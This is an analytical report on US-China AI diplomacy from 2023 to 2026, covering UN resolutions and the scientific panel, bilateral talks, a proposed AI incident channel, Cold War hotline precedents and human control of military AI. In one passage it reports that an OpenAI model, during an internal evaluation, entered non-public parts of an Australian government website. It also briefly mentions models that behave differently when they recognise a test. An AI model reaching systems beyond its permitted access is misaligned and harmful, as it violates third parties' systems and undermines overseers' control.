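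The exchange shows how two rivals can support the same words when doing so commits them to little. American diplomats could accept the phrase about business, and China could co-sponsor a text on human rights, because the resolutions did not bind the US Treasury or the Chinese police. Still, each country did support the other's text, and Fu called the two complementary. Diplomats who have bargained successfully over wording at least have contacts they can use in other negotiations.

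### A scientific panel and a disputed vote

In September 2024, members of the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue. They settled the details on 26 August 2025 in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

The panel's members serve for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they must write a report reviewing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. They present it at the Dialogue, an annual meeting of up to two days. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarize the discussion, so participants don't have to negotiate a text.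 The UN has to support both bodies largely from existing budgets and voluntary contributions.

Members adopted the AI resolution by consensus. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegate demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. Because American diplomats were willing to stand alone, their decision to let the AI resolution pass is slightly better evidence of the American position than joining a consensus usually is.

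Six months later, governments no longer all agreed. On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote in the General Assembly on the Secretary-General's list of AI panel members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

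The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions, including a state-owned bank.

Taken literally, the American objection is weak, because the panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue cannot make rules. It is stronger as a concern about what could follow. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue have to consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. An American official might reasonably expect these to appear later in standards or treaties, and prefer to object early. But that is at least as good a reason to take part in the consultations as to vote against the scientists.

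Nine days after the vote, the United States and Paraguay endorsed the New Delhi declaration. They were the two governments that had opposed a standing body to assess AI's risks, but both could accept a statement that did not mention those risks. The United States evidently objected to an institution that might produce findings or expectations outside US control, rather than to international texts about AI as such.

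China supported the panel but wanted it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain's delegate was more interested in how the panel would work and urged its members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. The two requests are compatible, but a panel with a small budget could not give full attention to both.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented its first report, and governments, companies and academics discussed divides between countries, human rights and how to make different national rules work together. The United Nations made safety one group of themes in the programme, alongside opportunities and access.

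At the opening, Secretary-General Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and more access for the billions of people without AI. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, spoke about deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). She said that 99 per cent of them were reportedly sexual and that 96 per cent targeted women and girls. Xinhua reported that participants wanted to move "from abstract ethics to concrete implementation".

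The meeting implemented nothing of that kind. It consisted mainly of a presentation of the panel's report and a discussion for the co-chairs to summarise. Guterres described the qualities of "any future agreement", so he evidently did not think the Dialogue had produced one. Members had asked for this kind of meeting in 2025, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not writing rules. It also gave smaller countries a place to question scientists and companies they would seldom meet otherwise. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Wang and Chen.

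### The Security Council

The Security Council deals with international peace, so its members need not exclude military AI from their discussions. At its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. China's warning was about losing control of AI, whereas the American one was about how governments such as China's might use AI they did control.

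The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summarises speakers at a Security Council debate in September 2025 as calling AI a "double-edged sword" that could help the world develop but could threaten humanity's existence if misused or made into a weapon. This describes dual-use in its broadest sense. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found the debate ironic because the Council's permanent members reflect the world of 1945 and AI develops faster than diplomats can reach consensus.

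On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council's ambassadors on AI's risks, according to ABC News. Sam Altman of OpenAI had slowed the company's development that month and written that competitive pressure on Americans did not justify recklessness. In the same week OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels to share news of threats and vulnerabilities.

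The briefing gave ambassadors information that few foreign ministries can get for themselves, from people who had seen the newest models. It also let companies present their own view of which risks matter and what governments should do. A briefing does not commit the Council's members to anything, and ambassadors can listen to a warning about AI without indicating what their governments would accept. A binding decision could pass only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it.

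### How far the two powers went together

The table shows where each text falls on the four levels of recognition (separate mentions, the same words, the same account of the danger, and willingness to give something up) and the five steps of cooperation.

| Text or meeting | United States | China | Dangers named | Level the two reached together | Step of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology | Second, with a start on the third | Joint statement; plan to meet again |
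| UN resolution, March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | Bias, false information, accidents, malicious actors | Second | Joint statement |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Signed | Attended only | Help with weapons, evading oversight, self-copying | First | Exchange of information planned, without China |
| UN resolution, July 2024 | Supported | Led | Unspecified "potential risks"; countries left behind | Second, barely | Joint statement |
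| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | False information | First | Joint statement, without the US |
| UN resolution, August 2025 | Let it pass; opposed the panel in 2026 | Supported | None; the panel is to assess them | Second, with a means of reaching the third | Regular talks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None | None | Joint statement |
| Security Council debates, 2023–2026 | Took part | Took part | Varied by speaker | First | Discussion |

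New Delhi is the odd case because both powers signed the same text, which would normally put them on the second level, but the text was not about risk. Judged by its signatories alone, the summit would look like the high point of the series.

Neither power reached the fourth level in any of these texts, because neither gave anything up. The Bletchley Declaration came closest to the third, since the signatories described how harm might arise and promised to study it together. It also had some value because it was public. In November 2023 each government knew that the other had openly acknowledged a possible catastrophe. By 2026, however, a Chinese official could not safely assume that Trump's administration still held the view that Biden's had endorsed.

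### Whether wide agreement is worth its wording

Critics say that governments reach wide consensus by agreeing to empty wording, and the summits are good evidence of this. Fortune found the New Delhi summit "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Empty wording might even do harm. Diplomats like to start from the most recent agreed text, so a government that wants to avoid discussing biological weapons can now propose the 2026 wording instead of the 2023 wording. Ministers can also announce a success, which makes it easier to put off harder work.

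One defence of such texts is that they create institutions. Bletchley led to the *International AI Safety Report*, Seoul to cooperation among safety institutes, and the 2025 resolution to a panel that produced its first report within five months of its appointment. This is true, but the institutions came from passages that gave somebody a task and often a date, and the noble phrases in the preamble had little to do with it. Members of the General Assembly specified how many scientists would sit on the panel, how often they would report and where they would present their findings. In the New Delhi text, signatories took note of voluntary platforms, but no government undertook to run or pay for one.

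The panel's history also suggests that consensus matters most at the start. American diplomats allowed the panel to be created in August 2025, and their later opposition could not stop the appointments because no state has a veto in the General Assembly. If Washington had wanted to prevent the panel, doing so would have been easiest during the negotiations.

The other reply is that declarations leave a record that people can appeal to, as dissidents appealed to the Helsinki Final Act. Drafters have used this record. Leaders at Seoul built on Bletchley and welcomed the American resolution, China's resolution reaffirmed the American one, and the signatories in Paris commended both earlier summits. The United States and China were again both signatories at New Delhi, but that declaration does not mention any previous summit by name.

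Someone also has to use the record to hold governments to their word. The Helsinki dissidents could quote what their governments had signed because it was specific about human rights. A scientist or legislator who wanted to hold Washington or Beijing to a promise on AI could use Bletchley's passage on catastrophic harm, but would find China's phrase "potential risks" less useful. The New Delhi text contains nothing to quote on the subject.

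The critics are right that the text from the most recent summit was empty, but a text doesn't have to be empty for both powers to sign it. The defenders can fairly claim only a few institutions and some sentences from 2023 and 2024 that neither power has been able to remove. The panel and the Dialogue will continue on their present terms only until the Assembly reviews them in its session starting in September 2027, when members may decide whether to renew them. By then the co-chairs should have finished their consultations on "common understandings", and governments will have had to decide whether those understandings name any danger.

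## Talks and incident warnings between the United States and China

In direct talks, the United States and China could in principle agree on something more exact than a summit declaration, because each has only one other party to satisfy, compared with 192 at the United Nations. They held one round of direct talks on AI in 2024 and began again in 2026. By late November 2026 they had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for warnings, and Trump said that he and Xi also favoured some "minimum guardrails".

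### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the first talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials held them in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Geneva meeting as mostly "setting up the table". Both governments acknowledged AI's opportunities and risks, but they issued separate readouts instead of a joint statement and announced no shared project or rules.

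The White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither side could resolve the other's complaint without changing a policy it considered vital.

That August, after the American national security adviser Jake Sullivan visited Beijing, the Chinese ministry announced that a second round would take place "at an appropriate time". It had not taken place when Biden left office. Several obstacles probably contributed. The American election was ten weeks away, the quarrel over chips continued, and the diplomats and security officials sent to Geneva had little technical work to carry forward. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because Biden and Xi agreed on a statement about human control of nuclear weapons that November. That may have been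 easier because it covered one narrow point unrelated to chips.

### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing. On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to fix their own software.

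The banks' concerns also help to explain why a finance minister was negotiating about AI. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send each other money. A criminal who broke into such a system would be a common danger, since neither government would gain from a theft in the other's country.

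Bessent attributed Beijing's interest in discussing guardrails to the American lead in AI, which he said it was "of utmost importance" to keep. If he was right, Beijing's interest should have faded as Chinese developers caught up. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmarks by about 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after DeepSeek's September release. China agreed to a dialogue that month and kept asking for closer coordination. This is mild evidence against Bessent's explanation, though Chinese officials may care less about benchmarks than about computing power, where the American lead is larger.

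Accounts differ on whether the May summit covered AI. A preview of the September summit, *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026), described AI as "surprisingly absent" from the Beijing talks. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying on 19 May that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between the governments. Since officials from both countries described such discussions within a week, AI almost certainly came up. Nobody had signed anything, though, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

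Bessent had said that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. In July the governments still had to settle who would attend, where, and what they would discuss, according to Quartz (2026). One source expected China to spend a month deciding which ministries to send. China wanted the talks to be technical rather than political.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

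On Sunday 20 September, trade negotiators met at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on chips and chip-making equipment were excluded. This kept the Geneva quarrel out of the talks, but also the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

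China's negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad". Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid, in-depth and constructive. Chinese officials did not say publicly whether they accepted the American proposal, but they accepted a channel by the end of the week.

When the presidents met at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead. He had earlier called warnings about AI safety a "hoax". He could still accept a channel for warnings, because it does not stop any American company from training or selling a model.

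ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was meant to make stability depend less on the two presidents' personal relations. That seems a fair description of the aim, but the AI talks grew out of trade consultations, and the presidents extended their tariff truce by only two months. A new tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

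### The September accounts, line by line

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages about AI that the two governments published after the summit, each only three sentences long.

| Point | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
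| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Apart from the name, the two governments' accounts differ only slightly. Both refer to a "next" exchange, so they evidently count the New York talks as the first. "By November" would have allowed an earlier meeting, but American officials later also gave November as the date.

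The United States and China disagree about what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, when asked about this the same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China "respects their choice of the term" and that the parties can talk further "to seek consensus". China would have no need to seek consensus on a term it had already adopted. Xi may have let Trump's wording pass out of politeness, and the White House may have treated that as agreement. When Bessent spoke of "superintelligence" in November, the Chinese journalists Shi and Liu (2026) still wrote "artificial intelligence" in *U.S. officials,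 experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*.

The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one in American executive documents, so the two texts should cover the same systems. But outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability. An official who understood it that way might conclude that an ordinary model's attack on a hospital was not an "SI incident" and need not be reported. The negotiators could avoid this problem by listing the effects that require a warning, whatever either side calls the technology.

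Chinese officials also differed among themselves about what the presidents had agreed. Xi's proposal to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI was missing from the official list of outcomes, but Foreign Minister Wang Yi then said that both presidents had agreed to it, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The American passage on AI contains nothing about misuse, so Wang's statement is best treated as a generous summary.

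The two governments disagree about whether the dialogue should extend to global rules for AI. When a journalist asked on 28 September whether it would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, Guo replied that China was willing to continue it but wanted the UN to remain the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In October, Wang told American visitors that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). This is close to what the White House's Michael Kratsios had ruled out when he said that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Stan notes that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two governments can put off this dispute for some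 time, because officials can warn each other about a dangerous agent without deciding who should write global rules.

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

American specialists expected little from the November session. At a Brookings discussion in October, Kyle Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, even those already known to the public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either side. Engineers might compare ways to test for loss of control, or to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need. Sheehan and Chan hoped the November session would lead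 to a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents that cross borders.

Bessent set out a somewhat larger agenda on 10 November, at the annual dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also expected each government to be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). China's public summary did not list the first two subjects (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

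If the governments exchanged best practices on testing, they would reach the third step of cooperation, the exchange of information. They could share general procedures more easily than the techniques that draw out a model's full abilities.

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but added that "we didn't get into the definition". He said the two presidents agreed that they "both have a strong interest" in the subject. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement to establish guardrails, which is a stronger claim than Trump made.

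In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". The article does not mention guardrails, or the dialogue and the channel that the governments had announced less than eight weeks earlier, and it attributes no view on AI to Trump. It reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it presents AI as part of Xi's remarks, not as a point of agreement.

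Trump's phrase and Xi's could describe the same measure. For example, both presidents could claim success if their countries required developers to keep a working off switch for every powerful agent. But Trump also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation, and a "minimum guardrail" could be anything from a company's voluntary test to a legal ban. Until someone defines the term, nobody can tell whether either government has kept the promise. The only more specific account came from Bessent, who said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, as AsiaOne reported.

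As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a date for that month's session, according to EconoTimes. The presidents spoke two days later, but a short exchange between leaders can't settle how to test a model or which incidents to report.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda. Given the smaller agenda and the American request that the G20 leave AI alone, the two presidents are more likely to produce something on AI by themselves than the full G20 is.

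### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel is an agreed line that one government uses to warn another of a serious event involving AI. Installing a secure telephone or message link is easier than making sure officials know when to use it and what to do when a message arrives.

| Requirement | What it is for | What the governments have published |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Tells officials which events to report | Nothing agreed; the US proposed "national security events" |
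| Named staff | Puts someone on duty who can reach decision-makers | Nothing |
| Time limit | Gets the warning through while it is still useful | Bessent's wish for prompt alerts, but no deadline |
| Authentication | Proves that a message comes from the other government | Nothing |
| Duty to answer | Stops the receiver from ignoring a message | Nothing |

Staffing matters because the government that receives a warning must pass it to the people who need it. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, as required, but the Russian bureaucracy did not pass the notice to its radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Yeltsin's aides activated the case he would have used to order a nuclear strike.

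Authentication has become harder because AI models can now imitate an official's voice or writing style. An impostor who sent a false warning might cause the crisis the channel was meant to prevent.

The governments have good reason to keep authentication codes secret, and perhaps the names of duty officers too. But the missing threshold is the most serious gap, because AI companies will usually learn of an incident first, and they can't report it properly unless they know the threshold and the deadline.

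An event in June 2026 shows how hard it would be to set a threshold for reporting incidents. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Officials would not report this incident if they judged it by damage, but they probably would if they judged it by what the model had proved able to do, since a company's test in one country had spread into a government's computers in another. The United States and Australia are allies, and Australian officials had little reason to suspect an attack. Chinese officials might have been more suspicious if an American model had entered a Chinese ministry's system.

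### Hotlines and the 1971 agreement

Cold War precedents meet some of these requirements. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important letters. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. Each side wrote in its own language, encrypted its messages, and sent regular test messages. Each also promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government.

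The hotline had staff, authentication and a rule about prompt delivery. It had no set threshold for sending a message. The leaders decided what was worth sending, and they had no duty to reply. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, he told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the planes were joining the war.

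In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of two kinds of incident if they could create a risk of nuclear war. The first was an accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained" incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, which required immediate notice. The side whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. The second was a warning system detecting unidentified objects or showing signs of interference. The two governments would use the hotline for urgent messages.

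The 1971 wording suits AI in one respect, because officials did not have to know the cause of an event before reporting it. The American proposal of "national security events" may be harder to apply in the first hour, when nobody can tell whether a disruption is an attack, a crime or a programming error. Negotiators could instead require a report of any unexplained event that the other side might reasonably mistake for an attack.

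AI is harder in other respects. Each superpower knew which nuclear weapons were its own and kept them under guard, but a government may not know that someone is running a modified copy of a model from one of its companies. EconoTimes describes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche also draws on Cold War contacts. LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

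The record of military hotlines between the United States and China is discouraging. Their defence ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who refused. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The two presidents did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until November 2023.

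The hotline equipment worked in 2023, so a better line would not have helped. Beijing sees contact partly as something that good relations make possible, while American officials want it most when relations are bad. In the Chinese view, a hotline may also encourage American forces to take risks near China's coast because they believe a phone call can contain the consequences. That objection applies less to AI incidents, because neither side chooses to have an accident to pressure the other. Even so, negotiators would be wise to agree in writing that the channel stays open during a dispute, and to make technicians responsible for answering, since they could acknowledge a message without waiting for a political decision.

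### A warning about a bank

Suppose a regional bank in New York begins sending duplicate payments at nine one morning. Engineers trace the instructions to an AI agent on rented servers in Singapore. The agent uses a model that a Chinese company published for anyone to download and that somebody has since modified. By ten, the bank has stopped all outgoing payments, and two other banks that were expecting money from it are short of cash.

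At least four explanations fit the evidence. A Chinese company may have lost control of an agent during a test, a criminal may have downloaded the model, a Chinese intelligence service may be attacking the bank, or the bank's own contractor may have set up a payment agent badly.

A warning would help most if a Chinese company had lost control of its agent and told its government quickly. Beijing could then send Washington the addresses and accounts the agent was using and explain how to shut it down. American officials could pass this on to every bank, and engineers might stop the agent within minutes. These details would also make it believable that the incident was an accident, which American officials couldn't check from an assurance alone. Engineers could soon see whether the shutdown instructions worked, and an attacker who wanted the disruption to continue would be unlikely to send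 them.

If a criminal were responsible, Beijing might know nothing about it. If Washington asked through the channel, Chinese officials could truthfully reply that they had no information, but the Americans would have no way to tell whether they were lying. Asking might still be worthwhile, because Chinese investigators could look for the criminal if the trail led to China, and the Treasury would have a reason to wait for an answer before blaming anyone.

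If the attack were deliberate, the channel would be of little use and could even do harm, because the Chinese side could deny everything or call the attack an accident to gain time. American officials would have to judge the reply against other evidence, as they would without a channel. If the American contractor were at fault, a quick exchange might keep officials from wrongly accusing China.

The channel could not restore the lost payments or prove who was responsible in any of these cases, and its warnings might arrive too late. If Chinese rules gave the company 24 hours to tell its ministry, and the ministry passed the report on within an hour, the warning could reach Washington a day after the bank had closed its systems. A short deadline between governments therefore does little good unless each government also sets a short deadline for its own companies.

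The company would have reasons to delay in any case, since reporting the incident might bring a fine at home or US sanctions. Its government might also hesitate, because a useful warning would have to explain how the agent got into the bank, and other banks might have the same weakness. To ease the company's concern, the two governments could agree that a prompt warning is not an admission of fault. To ease the government's concern, they could let the sender leave out the method of entry at first and give only what the bank needs to stop the agent.

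## Agreements on human control of military AI

Unlike a channel for warnings, a promise to keep humans in control of weapons could restrict how armed forces use AI, because a commander might have to wait for a person's decision when software could act sooner. The United States and China have made such a promise about nuclear weapons, and Treasury Secretary Bessent says that they have made a broader one about "major military actions". How much either promise restricts their armed forces depends on what the two governments mean by human control.

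### Four requirements

Officials use the phrase for at least four different requirements:

- A person approves each strike. Someone looks at the particular target and agrees to attack it before the weapon fires.
- A person can intervene. The weapon may fire by itself while someone watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on many warships works this way in its automatic mode, because an incoming missile leaves the crew only seconds.
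- A person is answerable. A commander bears responsibility for the result, even if nobody saw the target beforehand.
- A person alone decides on nuclear use. This leaves conventional weapons out altogether.

A commander who sends out a drone to hunt for radar transmitters may be fully accountable for it, but has not approved any particular strike and may be unable to call the drone back. An officer who approves hundreds of targets from a screen does approve each one, but perhaps without exercising much judgment.

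Neither American nor Chinese policy has insisted that a human approve each strike. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not include such approval. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Analysts generally think a weapon would need all five features to count as unacceptable, and few weapons would have them all. Both governments could therefore promise human control in good faith and still keep weapons that choose their own targets.

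### The nuclear statement of November 2024

At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary included this point too, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

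The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons was easy to make because neither side had to change anything. Sullivan did not believe that anyone was about to hand that control to AI. American policy had required human involvement since 2022, and Britain and France made the same commitment that year. Leaders also have a personal reason to keep the decision, since a president who delegated it would give up the greatest power of the office. A government might be tempted to automate if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order a reply. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation, but even Perimeter is thought to have relied on officers in a bunker to launch the missiles.

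The promise is also hard to verify. Vaynman and Volpe describe the difficulty of inspecting software inside weapons, and nuclear orders are an extreme case because they pass through some of the most secret equipment a state owns. Even an inspector who attended a drill would see only that a person turned the key, not whether that person had the time and information to refuse.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, 60 governments had backed the Blueprint for Action, a text on military AI. According to REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, they wanted human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Software might, for example, combine satellite and radar data and report that 200 missiles will land in twelve minutes. If the president then orders a reply, a human has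 made the decision, so both leaders have kept their word. Under the Seoul wording, people would also have to be in control of producing the warning.

In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His role was to help inform the decision, a step the Lima statement doesn't cover.

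China had refused to back the Seoul text. When a reporter asked whether China had since changed its position, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had this agreement when the presidents met in California a year earlier, and now they did. China may have accepted this agreement because its wording was narrower. The setting may also have mattered, because the Seoul text contained many other commitments and American allies were among the hosts.

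Sullivan defended the statement as a basic principle to build on, but admitted that he had no assurance that Trump would carry it out. Governments have built little on it so far. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. An expert commission had also proposed a legally binding agreement on human control over the authorisation of nuclear use, but governments left this out of their next summit text. In RSIS's view, nuclear-armed states want no conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. These refusals suggest that Washington and Beijing both prefer to state the principle themselves, without giving anyone else the right to ask how they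 follow it. They don't show that either has abandoned it, because a state can hold to the principle and still object to a resolution's other demands.

A promise that was easy to make can still be somewhat useful. An American or Chinese officer who opposed a plan to automate part of the nuclear chain of command could cite their president's statement, which would matter more if faster missiles made automation more attractive.

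### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Bessent's account of 20 November 2026 goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but he described the understanding in three ways in one interview, which AsiaOne quotes. He first said, most broadly, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added in the same sentence that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

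An agreement could require human involvement in every military decision, only in major actions, or only in starting an operation, and these rules would restrict an army very differently. The first would cover each strike and perhaps each choice of a supply route. The second would need a definition of "major", which might or might not cover an AI agent that shuts down a rival's power grid. The third is the weakest, since no government today would let software begin a war anyway, and once a president had given the order, everything afterwards could be automatic.

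"Involved" is also weak, since it could describe someone who only reads a summary after the event. Bessent spoke of decisions that SI makes, which implies that the machine decides and the human takes some part.

China's readout in Xinhua includes a general call by Xi for human control but does not mention military decisions. After Lima, both governments published the point about nuclear weapons. Bessent's version therefore has less support than the 2024 statement, although it is consistent with Xi's call. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed eight days later that neither side had explained how such an agreement would work.

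Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding. That is plausible if the understanding requires only what both armies already do. If it required a person to check every target, the side that checked less carefully could strike faster, so competition would strongly affect it. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, where waiting for human approval might do a defender the most harm.

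### From The Hague to A Coruña

Other governments have tried to write more detailed rules. The first REAIM summit on military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a Call to Action that more than 50 countries endorsed. RSIS notes that the United States and China were among them. The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia.

At the same summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse the November 2023 version accept that senior officials should oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, that a responsible human chain of command should govern military AI, and that forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of these commitments requires a person to approve each strike. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but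 China and Russia had not. The February draft had included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, which the drafters removed before November.

Governments put nearly the same sentence into the Seoul Blueprint in September 2024. Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* reported that South Korean officials acknowledged their text overlapped with much of the American one, but wanted a discussion that no single nation dominated. The Japan Times (2024) reported that 60 of the 96 participating countries backed the blueprint, including the United States, and that China, Russia and Israel were among those that refused.

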